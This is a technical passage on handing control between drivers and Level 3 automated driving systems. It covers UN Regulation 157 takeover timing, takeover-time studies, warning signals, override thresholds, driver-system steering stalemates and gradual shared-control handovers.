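Suppose the commuter falls asleep just after blinking and shifting in the seat. With the longest intervals allowed, 30 seconds pass before the system detects this, the warning lasts another 15, and the transition phase takes at least ten more. The car therefore drives for at least 55 seconds with a sleeping driver before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers almost two kilometres in 55 seconds. A manufacturer can use shorter intervals, and the system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time.

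Travelling two kilometres on a clear road is harmless because the system is driving. The danger is an unplanned event during the first 30 seconds. If the system detects roadworks 20 seconds after the commuter falls asleep, its software still records the driver as available. It asks the sleeping commuter to take over, and they have to wake up before they can respond.

A driver can also be available without being ready to take over. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, and so passes the check while knowing nothing about the traffic. The check is designed to allow this because Level 3 permits the driver to look away. It rules out an empty seat and, after a delay, a sleeping driver, but it does not establish that the driver could control the car in its present situation, which Nilsson and colleagues tried to estimate with their controllability sets.

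### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The current version of Regulation 157 took effect in January 2023, and later amendments appear not to have changed the timing of takeover demands. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of changes, summarises four supplements that the UN's vehicle forum had adopted by June 2025. They cover topics such as lane changes, electromagnetic interference and the system's status after the engine starts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that the drafts going to a vote in March 2027 concern approval across several countries and the manufacturer's safety management.

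A broader regulation may matter more. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general in June 2026. The draft, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). A related proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 once they have approval under the new rules.

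The new approach relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary of the framework, describes a requirement that the system verify the user's readiness before it transfers control. If regulators interpret readiness strictly, the requirement would go beyond checking that the driver is awake and would directly address unfair transitions.

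### How long drivers take

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on takeover time, which researchers measure in different ways. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), who reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, measured it from the demand to the driver's first deliberate input. Experimenters usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its range. A driver can do either while still working out what is happening on the road.

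Zhang and colleagues, cited in the review, analysed 520 takeover cases and found mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 98 metres in the average time and 715 metres in the longest. The longest time is a mean, so some drivers probably took longer.

Takeover times from real cars can be much shorter. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from them. But manufacturers' reports usually come from test drivers who are paid to watch the road, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter using a laptop would take over.

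How quickly a driver responds to a request to take over depends on the traffic and on what the driver was doing. Körber and colleagues found that young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation raised the light-traffic average only to 2.76 seconds. Older drivers in that experiment were no slower, but Li and colleagues found that among drivers who were reading, young drivers averaged 3.61 seconds and older drivers 4.33. Heavy traffic is therefore a poor time to ask the driver to take over, because the driver needs longer to respond and has less room for error.

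#### The slowest drivers

The average takeover time is a poor guide to whether a handover will stall, because takeover times are usually skewed to the right, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a few taking far longer. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took back control at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no emergency ahead. The fastest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26. Under Regulation 157, a car could have begun its minimum risk manoeuvre more than 15 seconds before the slowest driver responded.

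The number of failed handovers depends heavily on the shape of the response-time distribution's tail. The older readers in the experiment by Li and colleagues had a mean response time of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a normal distribution, about one in 1,000 would exceed ten seconds. If they followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed reaction times, with the same mean and standard deviation, about 12 in 1,000 would. It is impossible to tell which distribution is right from a small sample, since both predict that nearly every participant will respond in time. A manufacturer with 100,000 handovers a day would quickly notice the difference between about 100 late responses a day and about 1,200.

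The mean takeover time leaves out drivers who never respond, since they have no takeover time. If 98 out of 100 drivers respond after an average of three seconds and two sleep through the warning, the mean is still three seconds. A designer should therefore ask for the number of non-responders separately, along with a high percentile such as the 99th. Experiments probably also understate the problem, because volunteers testing an automated car in a laboratory expect to have to do something.

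#### Why more time is not always better

Most experiments give drivers a time budget, which is the time from the demand until the car would reach the limit of what its system can handle. Liang and colleagues found recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but when Gold and colleagues tested it, they found that drivers still knew little about their surroundings.

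Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues at 60 km/h, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, then fell slightly to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. A takeover time measured in an emergency therefore underestimates how long the same driver would take at a routine exit. Only a few of the experiments used a budget close to the ten seconds in the regulation. In one, by Melcher and colleagues, drivers at 100 km/h took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to take over, with a median of 3.5 seconds.

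Drivers need time after their first input to stabilise the car and deal with the hazard. Liang and colleagues found that, across the experiments, the recommended time budgets exceeded takeover times by an average of 6 seconds. In one study they cite, keeping collisions below the target rate required a margin of at least 4 seconds. With a ten-second budget and a six-second margin, the driver has to begin taking over within 4 seconds. Regulation 157 lets the warning intensify as late as that point, so a driver who reacts only to a stronger warning given then will use up part of the margin.

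A late response is less dangerous under the regulation than the experiments suggest, though, as long as the system can keep driving for the full ten seconds. In an experiment, the car typically reaches an obstacle when the time budget runs out, whereas under the regulation the system begins to stop the car after ten seconds and the driver can still take over.

Huang and Pitts warn that if the budget is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. The review describes the overall pattern as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. But people disagree about where the peak is. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

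Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, in which the system predicts how long a driver will need to take over in a given situation and adds a buffer. Regulation 157 allows this for planned events, where the system can issue the demand earlier for a driver who is reading than for one who is watching the road. The system cannot issue the demand earlier for unplanned events, such as a load that has just fallen off a truck. The prediction also has to be accurate for the slowest drivers, who most need the extra time and appear least often in the data.

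### Sound, light, vibration and braking

The choice of signal affects how quickly drivers respond, but less than one might expect. Yoon and colleagues tested seven signal combinations on drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video before an urgent takeover in light traffic. The table gives the mean takeover times.

| Signal | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
| --- | --- | --- |
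| Light | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Light and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Light and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Every pair of signals worked better than any single signal, but adding a third brought no clear improvement. The largest difference was 0.54 seconds, or about 20 metres at 130 km/h, between light alone and light with vibration for drivers watching a video. The standard deviations were between 0.80 and 1.35 seconds, so times varied more among drivers who received the same warning than average times did between warnings.

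Combining signals helps because each can fail to reach the driver in a different way. A driver looking at a laptop may not see a light on the wheel, one wearing headphones may not hear a chime, and one whose hands are off the wheel won't feel it vibrate. All three would still feel a vibrating seat or a tightening seat belt. The Scottish Law Commission's requirements for a transition demand include a clear, multi-sensory signal and enough time for the driver to gain awareness of the situation.

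A brake jerk is a short, sharp application of the brakes that the driver feels in the whole body. It is hard to miss and slows the car slightly, but following drivers also have to react to it. At low speed it may stop the car, so Regulation 157, which generally bans stopping during the transition phase, makes an exception for haptic warnings that begin below 20 km/h. The regulation also allows very brief braking harder than 4 m/s² during the minimum risk manoeuvre, as a last attempt to rouse the driver.

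#### One stage or two

A single-stage warning starts at full strength, while a two-stage warning starts gently and intensifies if the driver doesn't respond. Suppose a dozing driver ignores a light and a chime but takes control seven seconds after the seat starts vibrating. If the vibration starts with the takeover demand, the driver takes control seven seconds after the demand. If it starts four seconds later, the driver takes control after eleven seconds, when the car may already be stopping because the system has treated the driver as unresponsive.

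The argument for starting gently is that most demands are routine. A driver whose seat shakes at every exit may come to dread the system or ignore it, and one who is startled may jerk the wheel. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers tend to overreact when time is short, and an alarm that makes a routine exit feel like an emergency could plausibly provoke the same reaction.

Regulation 157 requires the warning to intensify within four seconds but lets manufacturers do it sooner, so the first stage can be shorter when the situation is worse. It would make sense to give the driver the full four seconds when the car is approaching its exit, but to vibrate the seat immediately for roadworks or when the driver has just failed the availability check. For planned events such as an exit, the car could also give notice a minute or two ahead, before the demand, so that the driver can finish a sentence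 and close the laptop without using up any of the ten seconds.

### Warnings in a Level 2 car

A Level 2 car also warns drivers who have stopped paying attention, but the warning reminds them of a responsibility they already have. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs these systems. Its warnings are timed from when the driver takes their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, whereas Level 3 timing starts when the system issues a takeover request.

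The table shows the latest time at which each step may occur at speeds above 10 km/h, under the version of the regulation that took effect in September 2024. The paragraphs on hands-off driving were blank in that version, and the UN forum has since received proposals to amend the regulation, so designers need to check the current text.

| Step | After the hands leave the wheel | After the eyes leave the road |
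| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 s, or 20 s | 8 s |
| Alert telling the driver to take direct control | no separate step | 13 s |
| The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s |

Manufacturers may skip steps in the sequence or start at a later one. The driver ends a request to look at the road by looking back at it for long enough, and the regulation requires at least 200 milliseconds. Looking at the instrument panel doesn't count. For the direct control alert, the driver has to steer without assistance and, in some cases, control the speed as well. If the driver fails to respond to the whole sequence more than once, the system must become unavailable until the car is next started.

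A Level 2 car has to begin stopping after eighteen seconds of driver inattention. This is longer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157, although inattention is more dangerous at Level 2 because only the driver is responsible for noticing hazards. At 130 km/h, the car covers 181 metres before it has to first ask the driver to look at the road, and 650 metres before it has to begin stopping. The assistance may still brake for an obstacle while the driver is looking away, but the regulation covering it does not require it to recognise every situation.

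The monitoring also cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, a limit UNECE acknowledges, because the camera detects only where the driver's eyes are pointing. A driver who looks ahead with a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else receives no warning.

A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 driving needs two warning sequences with different meanings. A chime in Level 2 mode may mean that the driver should have been watching all along, while one in Level 3 mode may mean that the driver is being asked to take over within the next few seconds. A driver who confuses the two could treat a Level 2 warning as the start of a ten-second grace period, leaving nobody watching the road. Regulation 171 requires the driver assistance status display to be clearly different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. The sounds and vibrations should differ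 as well, since a driver who has looked away will notice them before the display.

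## Deciding which driver inputs count as taking over

A driver takes over by moving a wheel, a pedal or a switch, and the software has to infer from that movement whether the driver means to drive. An override is an input strong or deliberate enough to displace the system's control. A low override threshold means that a knee against the wheel or a startled grab can end the automation and put the driver in charge by accident, but a high one forces a driver who means to steer to push against the steering motor.

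### Taking over by accident

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers about cars they had owned for at least six months. Twelve of them drove Teslas. A Model Y driver in Washington state said most of his transitions were accidental. He taps the brake by reflex when he heads into a corner, and the system switches off. A Model 3 driver in North Carolina found that just brushing the pedal with his foot switched the system off.

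The Washington driver has a similar problem with the steering wheel. His car detects his presence from the force on the wheel, so he rests an elbow on the armrest to keep up a steady pull. If something makes him flinch, he grabs the wheel and takes control, which he described as "it's yours. Oh, I didn't want it." He has to pull hard enough to show that he is there, but not hard enough to take over.

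Raising the upper threshold would help the driver who didn't want control, but it could have hurt a Californian in the same study who did. At some roadworks, the lane line ran against a concrete barrier and in places under it, and he grabbed the wheel to steer away. The force on the wheel may be much the same in both cases.

The study had only 16 volunteers, 13 of them men, so it cannot show how often accidental takeovers happen. Their cars also had assistance systems that the driver has to supervise, so anyone who switched one off by accident was at least supposed to be watching the road, whereas a driver in a Level 3 car might be watching a film.

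### Why attention should change the threshold

Some made-up numbers show how the two kinds of error trade off. Half a kilogram hanging from the side of a steering wheel's rim produces a twist of about one newton metre (Nm). Suppose accidental pushes average 1 Nm with a standard deviation of 0.8 Nm, deliberate ones average 4 Nm with a standard deviation of 1 Nm, and both are normally distributed.

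| Override threshold | Accidental pushes that end the automation | Deliberate inputs that have no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 Nm | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 Nm | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| 2 Nm if the driver is watching the road, otherwise 3 Nm | 1.6% | 3.6% |

The last row assumes that drivers are watching the road during nine in ten deliberate inputs but only one in ten accidental ones. Moving a fixed threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A threshold that depends on attention keeps both errors fairly low because it uses a second piece of evidence about what the driver wants. It would not help the Washington driver, because he flinches while watching the road and his car would therefore apply the lower threshold.

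### What Regulation 157 counts as taking over

The United Nations rules for Level 3 lane keeping systems follow the approach in the last row. The steering threshold must include both a force and a duration, and must vary with criteria that include the driver's attentiveness. The driver counts as attentive if the system confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or directing their head movements mainly towards the driving task.

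The regulation requires a "reasonable threshold" that prevents unintentional override, but it doesn't specify a force or duration. The manufacturer must justify its choice to the technical service, which carries out the approval tests. Two approved cars can therefore need quite different amounts of force, and a driver who switches between them may discover the difference only when trying to take over.

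The driver must deliberately switch the system on, and must be in the seat, belted and available. The car must also be on a permitted type of road in suitable conditions, with a working data recorder, and must have passed a self-check. The system is off by default each time the driver starts the car, but an automatic stop-start system doesn't reset it, so the driver doesn't have to switch it on again each time traffic moves.

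The rules for taking over depend heavily on whether the driver is holding the wheel.

| Driver's input | Not holding the wheel | Holding the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering beyond the threshold | The input has priority over the system's steering, but the system stays active | The system switches off |
| Braking harder than the system | The driver controls the braking and the system keeps steering; a firm enough press starts a transition demand | The system switches off |
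| Pressing the accelerator | The manufacturer may let the driver control the speed, within limits; a firm enough press starts a transition demand | The system switches off if the press overrides it |
| Switching on an indicator | A transition demand starts | A transition demand starts |
| Using the off switch | The system must first make sure that the driver has control of the steering | The system switches off |
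| Holding the wheel and paying attention, with no other input | Does not apply | The system switches off, but only during a transition demand or a minimum risk manoeuvre |

Requiring the driver to hold the wheel prevents several kinds of accidental deactivation. A knee can push the wheel hard enough to override the steering, but the system stays active because the driver is not holding the wheel. If a driver brakes hard with both hands on a laptop, the car slows and the system issues a transition demand but keeps steering.

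The brake is less protected against accidental use when the driver has a hand on the wheel. The steering threshold and the off switch must both guard against unintentional use, and for the switch the regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. But any braking harder than the system's own counts as an override, and with a hand on the wheel, such an override switches the system off. When the car is cruising at a steady speed, the system isn't braking, so a light tap would be enough. The reflex that catches out the two Tesla drivers could therefore end Level 3 driving too.

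The wording on the off switch may confuse designers. The paragraph on switching off during a transition demand lists overrides and an attentive grip, but not the off switch, while the paragraph on when the minimum risk manoeuvre begins counts the switch as a response. Counting it is more sensible, because a driver who holds the wheel and makes a protected double press has accepted control about as clearly as possible.

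#### When the system may resist the driver

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can "override the system, at any time", but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may reduce or suppress any driver input that it detects would create an imminent risk of collision, defined as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. At 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 130 metres. If the driver steers towards a lane with a stationary queue 100 metres ahead, the system may therefore keep the car in its current lane.

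If the system is carrying out an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the risk of collision has gone. For severe failures, the manufacturer may use different strategies for both override and deactivation, but must declare them, and the technical service assesses whether they still allow a safe transition.

Suppression can prevent a crash when the driver hasn't seen a motorcycle alongside, but it can also cause one if the motorcycle is a false detection and the driver is steering away from something the sensors missed. The regulation sets no maximum duration for suppression, so it lasts as long as the system detects a risk. A designer who wants every wait to end within a set time has to decide what happens if the detection never clears.

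### How a driver and a system can keep steering against each other

A driver can also end up fighting the system when there is no risk of collision. Suppose the commuter wants to leave the motorway at 60 km/h and steers towards the slip road with 2 Nm, while the system tries to stay in lane. The override threshold is 3 Nm. The steering motor pulls back with 4 Nm for every metre the car is from the middle of its lane. All of these figures are illustrative. When the car has moved 0.45 metres, the net torque is

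2.0 − (4 × 0.45) = 0.2 Nm.

This small remainder still moves the car outwards, but more and more weakly. At 0.5 metres off centre, the motor pulls back with exactly 2 Nm and the net torque is zero. Once the car has settled there, it runs parallel to the lane markings. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide is still 0.3 metres inside the line.

The situation continues because the driver's push on the wheel is below the threshold for an override, and the car is still inside its lane, so nothing triggers the system to give up control. The driver may mistake the resistance for heavy steering and keep pushing. At this speed, the car reaches the end of a 200-metre exit lane in 12 seconds and misses the exit.

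The calculation leaves out tyre forces and the slope of the road, and real controllers are more complicated. Many also correct for errors that have built up over time, so they would gradually increase their pull until the car was back in the middle of the lane, with the driver still pushing at 2 Nm. The conflict is then harder to notice from outside because the car seems to be driving perfectly.

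The driver can break the stalemate by pushing harder, but the takeover may feel unpleasant. When the push reaches 3 Nm, the car is 0.75 metres off centre and five centimetres from the line. The motor's opposing torque then cuts out, and the net torque jumps from zero to 3 Nm toward the next lane. With a threshold of 1 Nm, the car would be only 0.25 metres off centre and the jump would be a third as large. A high threshold therefore makes the takeover rougher as well as later, which is one reason some designs blend the two inputs instead of switching between them.

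Requiring a minimum duration can also leave control unresolved. If an override requires 3 Nm for 0.3 seconds, a driver who repeatedly tugs the wheel with 4 Nm for 0.2 seconds will never trigger it. An easy fix is for the software to add up the time spent tugging over a few seconds instead of restarting the timer after each tug.

Regulation 157 does not rule out the stalemate at the exit. Using the pedals or indicator can trigger a transition demand, but no such rule covers steering that stays below the threshold. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the commuter signals. Once the indicator has started a transition demand, the commuter can take over just by holding the wheel and looking at the road. A commuter who forgets to signal gets no demand and has to turn the wheel with more force.

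Thick gloves can stop the system from recognising that a commuter has taken over, even if the commuter signals. If the rim sensor doesn't detect their hands, an attentive grip doesn't count, and steering beyond the threshold gives the driver priority without switching the system off. Ten seconds or more after the demand, the system may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre and brake while the driver is steering up the slip road. A designer can avoid this by treating a strong, sustained twist of the wheel as evidence of a hand, though the system might then mistake a knee for a hand.

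Manufacturers could easily overlook stalemates in their own data. United Nations rules require the vehicle's recorder to log overrides, transition demands and any suppression of a driver's input, but they don't require it to log a push below the threshold. The list of reasons for deactivation also has no entry for an attentive grip. The driver's twelve seconds of pushing would therefore go unrecorded unless the manufacturer logs more than the rules require.

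### Ways out of the stalemate

#### A time limit

The system could have a limit of, say, two seconds to respond to a steady push. Issuing a transition demand at that point is better than switching off, which would be wrong if the push came from a knee, or continuing to resist, which would prolong the stalemate. The system keeps driving while it checks whether the driver wants to take over. If the driver then needs another second to hold the wheel and look at the road, the whole process takes three seconds and uses 50 of the exit lane's 200 metres.

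However, a driver whose knee accidentally sets off a transition demand cannot cancel it and return to the film, but has to take over and then switch the system on again. If this happened on every trip, drivers might learn to take over without looking properly, so the force needed to trigger a demand should be greater than the weight of a resting arm.

#### A lower threshold after a transition demand

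A push on the wheel is stronger evidence that the driver intends to take over if the system has already issued a takeover demand. After a demand, Regulation 157 accepts even a grip with no steering force at all, provided that the driver is attentive. This should prevent most stalemates during the transition phase, but it doesn't help a driver who starts steering before any demand.

It also makes an accidental takeover more likely. The commuter hears the chime, steadies one hand on the wheel while putting the laptop away, and glances at the road. A grip on the wheel is supposed to be a response to the demand, but a sensor cannot easily tell such a grip from one used for balance. The regulation sets no minimum length for the glance, leaving the manufacturer to specify and justify how the system confirms attention.

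A stricter test of attention would help. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a gaze criterion in the draft Regulation 185, the broader set of UN rules for automated driving systems. The criterion refers to "the driving task relevant area". According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance that the drafting group accepted in spring 2026 divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the driver may need to have looked at one zone or several. Before a takeover in heavy traffic, the system could reasonably require a look at both the road and a mirror, because a driver who is only putting a laptop away is less likely to do both.

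#### A required button press

With a button, neither the driver nor the software has to judge how much force counts as taking over. A protected button is also hard to press by accident. Both advantages suit a planned handover.

But if the button is the only way to take over, a driver who steers without pressing it can't take control, however hard they turn the wheel. The Californian at the concrete barrier had no time for a double press. An extra step can also confuse drivers who aren't in a hurry. The UN's steering rules sometimes required a driver to press the same control twice to get both lane keeping and assisted lane changes. A proposal to amend those rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, called the second press "confusing for the driver since it makes the manipulation more complex".

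The three remedies work best together because they help at different moments. The time limit turns an unexplained push into a transition demand, after which a lighter input is enough to take over. The button lets a driver take over even when the system doesn't detect their grip, provided the button doesn't depend on the same faulty sensor. Regulation 157 allows the manufacturer to put the off switch on the steering wheel instead of separately confirming that the driver is holding the wheel, so a driver in thick gloves could still use the switch.

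### Taking over only the steering or only the speed

An override can also be partial. If the commuter brakes without touching the wheel, they control the braking and the system controls the steering. This is less dangerous than a car that nobody steers, because both parts of the driving task still have a controller. Regulation 157 also keeps this split in control short in most cases, because a firm press on the brake starts a transition demand. A press too light to start one can still override the system's speed control, and the regulation sets no deadline in that case. Someone resting a foot on the brake could hold the car well below the speed of the traffic without taking over or receiving a demand.

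The opposite combination, in which the driver steers and the system controls the speed, is riskier at an exit. Suppose a driver steers onto the slip road, feels the steering motor stop resisting and assumes that the whole system has switched off. If the system is still holding 110 km/h, the car reaches a bend with a radius of 150 metres at a sideways acceleration of 6.2 m/s², about the limit of tyre grip on a wet road. The driver can't slow the car by easing off the accelerator, because they weren't pressing it. Regulation 157 prevents this by requiring the whole system to switch off when a driver holding the wheel overrides the steering.

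At Level 2, partial override is normal. The UNECE regulation on driver assistance defines an override as an action by which the driver temporarily intervenes, and treats a system as Level 1 while it provides only steering or only speed control. Assistance can also go into stand-by, in which it remains on but produces no control output. It may be ready to resume, or something may be preventing it. The driver needs to know which part of the assistance is still working. One driver whom Perry and Ammari interviewed had learned to intervene when leaving a highway for a rural road because his Tesla did not slow down soon enough. He expected the problem, but a driver who believed the speed control was off would not.

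### Whether assistance may switch on after a takeover

When a Level 3 system switches off, the car could return to fully manual driving or drop to Level 2. Regulation 157 bans switching automatically to any function that continuously steers or controls the speed, except for corrective steering that gradually withdraws its support while the driver gets used to steering again. Emergency braking, stability control and similar safety systems must stay on.

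In November 2020, CLEPA, which represents car parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents carmakers, tried to remove the ban by proposing that continuous assistance be allowed to switch on automatically after deactivation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN working party on automated vehicles kept a group of pending proposals on its agenda for reference in February 2021, and the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 still contains the ban. OICA had previously raised a related concern about lane keeping assistance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ACSF Category B1 (LKAS) Concern with “Default-on” strategy*. It worried that if only a deliberate action by the driver could reactivate a system they had switched off, the system could not be on by default should lane keeping become mandatory.

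The case for automatic assistance is strongest after an accidental takeover. Suppose the commuter, with a hand on the wheel, brushes the brake pedal, misses the signal that the system has switched off, and goes back to the film. If the car is pointing half a degree off the direction of the lane at 60 km/h, it drifts sideways at about 15 centimetres per second. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, it crosses the line after five and a half seconds. A Level 2 system would keep the car in its lane and, if it monitored the driver's eyes, would soon warn the commuter to look at the road.

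After a deliberate takeover, automatic assistance can cause the problem that the driver has just escaped. When the commuter finally overrides the system at the exit, Level 2 lane keeping switches on and the steering motor pulls the car back towards the motorway lane. Automatic assistance also hides the change from a driver who has misunderstood it, because the car still behaves much as it did at Level 3. In a manual car, the driver would soon notice that nothing was steering, but possibly too late.

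One compromise would allow only assistance that the driver can easily override and that fades out, which is close to the existing exception for corrective steering. This would protect a driver who took over by accident for a few seconds without resisting one who meant to leave the motorway. Better driver monitoring strengthens the case for going further, since much of the danger comes from drivers who look away because they think they are still at Level 3. The UN group drafting the broader rules has not settled the question. The GlobalAutoRegs work plan of May 2026 lists deactivation and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance among the existing items that need amendment or improvement.

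## Transferring control gradually instead of all at once

In a gradual handover, the driver and the system steer together for a few seconds while the system's share of the steering shrinks. This reduces the jolt of a sudden override. But neither is fully in control during those seconds, and the design needs a rule for ending the shared steering.

### What the driver feels at the wheel

The terms "traded" and "shared" control go back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) adopts their definitions, in which human and computer do the same task at different times under traded control and at the same time under shared control.

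Suppose a gentle bend needs a steady 2 Nm of torque on the steering wheel. Under traded control, the motor supplies all of it until the handover and none afterwards, so the driver has to go from 0 to 2 Nm almost at once. Under shared control, the motor might supply 1 Nm and the driver the other 1 Nm, with the motor's share falling over the next few seconds.

Most research on shared driving concerns haptic shared control, in which a motor adds a guiding torque to a steering wheel that still turns the front wheels mechanically. Drivers feel very little while they follow the system's planned path. If they leave it, they feel a pull back towards it, which they can overrule by steering harder, without switching the system off. Many cars already have a simple version, lane keeping assistance. A car can also share control of one part of the driving task and trade control of the other, for example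 by combining shared steering with cruise control that handles speed alone.

### The two-phase haptic interface

In the simplest gradual handover, the motor's torque fades at a fixed rate once the driver starts to steer. At 2.5 Nm per second, a torque of 2 Nm fades to zero in 0.8 seconds, whether or not the driver is ready. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead ties the transfer to the driver's measured ability.

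A camera system rates the driver's attention as high or low. The steering system estimates the stiffness of the driver's arms, which rises with muscle activity, and rates it as high above 2.5 Nm per radian. The two ratings set the driver's maximum share of the steering.

| Attention and arm stiffness | Rated ability | Ceiling on the driver's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both low | Low | 30% |
| One high, one low | Medium | 60% |
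| Both high | High | 90%, rising to 100% once the driver's share reaches 90% |

The driver's actual share, α, is

α = min(c, D / R)

where c is the ceiling, D is the torque the driver applies and R is the torque that would keep the car in the middle of its lane. Two motors supply the rest. One acts on the steering wheel with a haptic torque, H, which the driver feels. The other sits at the far end of the steering column and adds the automation's torque, A, further down:

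A = R − D − H

The total, D + A + H, therefore always equals R, however badly the driver steers.

While the driver's share is below 60%, the haptic torque guides the driver. The controller assumes that a driver responds to a push on the wheel after a short delay:

λH = τ × (rate of change of D) + D

Here τ is the driver's reaction time and λ is how strongly the haptic torque affects the driver's own steering. The controller uses this model to predict a short time ahead and choose the torque that brings α close to the ceiling without pushing harder than necessary.

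From 60% upwards, in the second phase, the haptic torque only corrects:

H = cR − D

On the bend that needs 2 Nm, a driver with high ability might supply 1.5 Nm. The driver's share is then 75% and the ceiling is 90%, so the haptic torque is 0.9 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.3 Nm and the automation adds the last 0.2 Nm. When the driver reaches 1.8 Nm, the share is 90% and the ceiling rises to 100%, so the automation's torque drops to zero and the haptic motor supplies the remaining 0.2 Nm. If the share then stays between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds, the haptic torque also stops and the driver has full control.

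Lv and colleagues tested this in a real car on a closed test area, with 26 drivers who were reading the news on a phone when the demand came. The car travelled at 36 km/h and controlled its own speed, so the drivers only had to steer. Each driver took over in a curve and in a lane change, once with the two-phase interface and once with the fixed fade of 2.5 Nm per second. The mean takeover time with the two-phase interface was 4.4 seconds in both manoeuvres, compared with 8.0 seconds in the curve and 7.9 seconds in the lane change with the fixed fade. Lv and colleagues report a 51% reduction for the curve, but their means give 45%. Steering was also more consistent with the two-phase interface, and drivers rated the feel of the wheel 3.7 out of 5 for pleasantness.

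The result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the new interface. Takeover time here means the time until the driver's share has held above 90% for 1.5 seconds, and the haptic torque pushes drivers towards meeting that criterion. Drivers with the fixed fade had no such help. It would be more informative to compare how well both groups steered in the ten seconds after the motors had stopped, when neither group was being helped.

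The completion test also fails to detect drivers who steer too hard, because the formula caps the driver's share at 100%. A driver who applies 3 Nm in the same bend gets a share of 100%, even though the haptic motor is applying 1 Nm in the opposite direction to keep the car in its lane. If this lasts 1.5 seconds, the driver passes, the motor's torque is removed, and the steering torque suddenly rises from 2 Nm to 3 Nm. A designer could prevent this by failing any driver who applies more than, say, 110% of the required torque.

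Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the test hardly works on a straight road, because the required torque is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. They suggest accepting the takeover there if the driver has both hands on the wheel and keeps it near the centre for a while. This much weaker test would apply to most motorway driving, because motorways are mostly straight.

### A driver who never passes the test

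Suppose the commuter is watching the road and steering well, but sunglasses keep the camera from confirming where they are looking. The system rates attention as low and ability as medium, so the ceiling stays at 60%. The commuter supplies 1.8 of the 2 Nm, or 90%, but the formula caps the share at 60%. Better steering cannot raise the recorded share to 90%, so the handover cannot finish.

The wheel may even resist the driver. Lv and colleagues give two conditions for the second phase, and these conflict here because the share has reached 60% but the driver's ability is still only medium. If the second phase begins anyway, the haptic torque is 0.6 × 2 − 1.8 = −0.6 Nm. The commuter, who is doing nearly everything right, feels the motor push the wrong way while the automation adds 0.8 Nm further down the column. Pushing harder increases the resistance, much as in the stalemate at the motorway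 exit.

A second driver might be rated correctly but still fail by hovering around the threshold, holding 90% for 1.4 seconds, dropping to 88% and starting again.

The published method has no time limit for either driver, so a car that used it would need one. The limit has to allow for slow drivers but fit within the transition phase. In a ten-second phase, a driver must reach 90% by 8.5 seconds to complete the 1.5-second hold. The drivers in the experiment managed this easily, but they were awake and had been told to take over as fast as they could.

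The designer then has to decide who drives when time runs out. Giving the driver full control would be right for the commuter in sunglasses but unfair to someone who really is unfit to drive. Keeping the system in control is safer if it can still drive. The method depends on this throughout because it has to keep calculating the required torque. The default should therefore be to withdraw the driver's share of control over about a second and let the fallback begin. The commuter also needs a way to take full control that doesn't rely on the camera or the stiffness estimate, such as a protected off switch.

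### Whether the driver or the system started it

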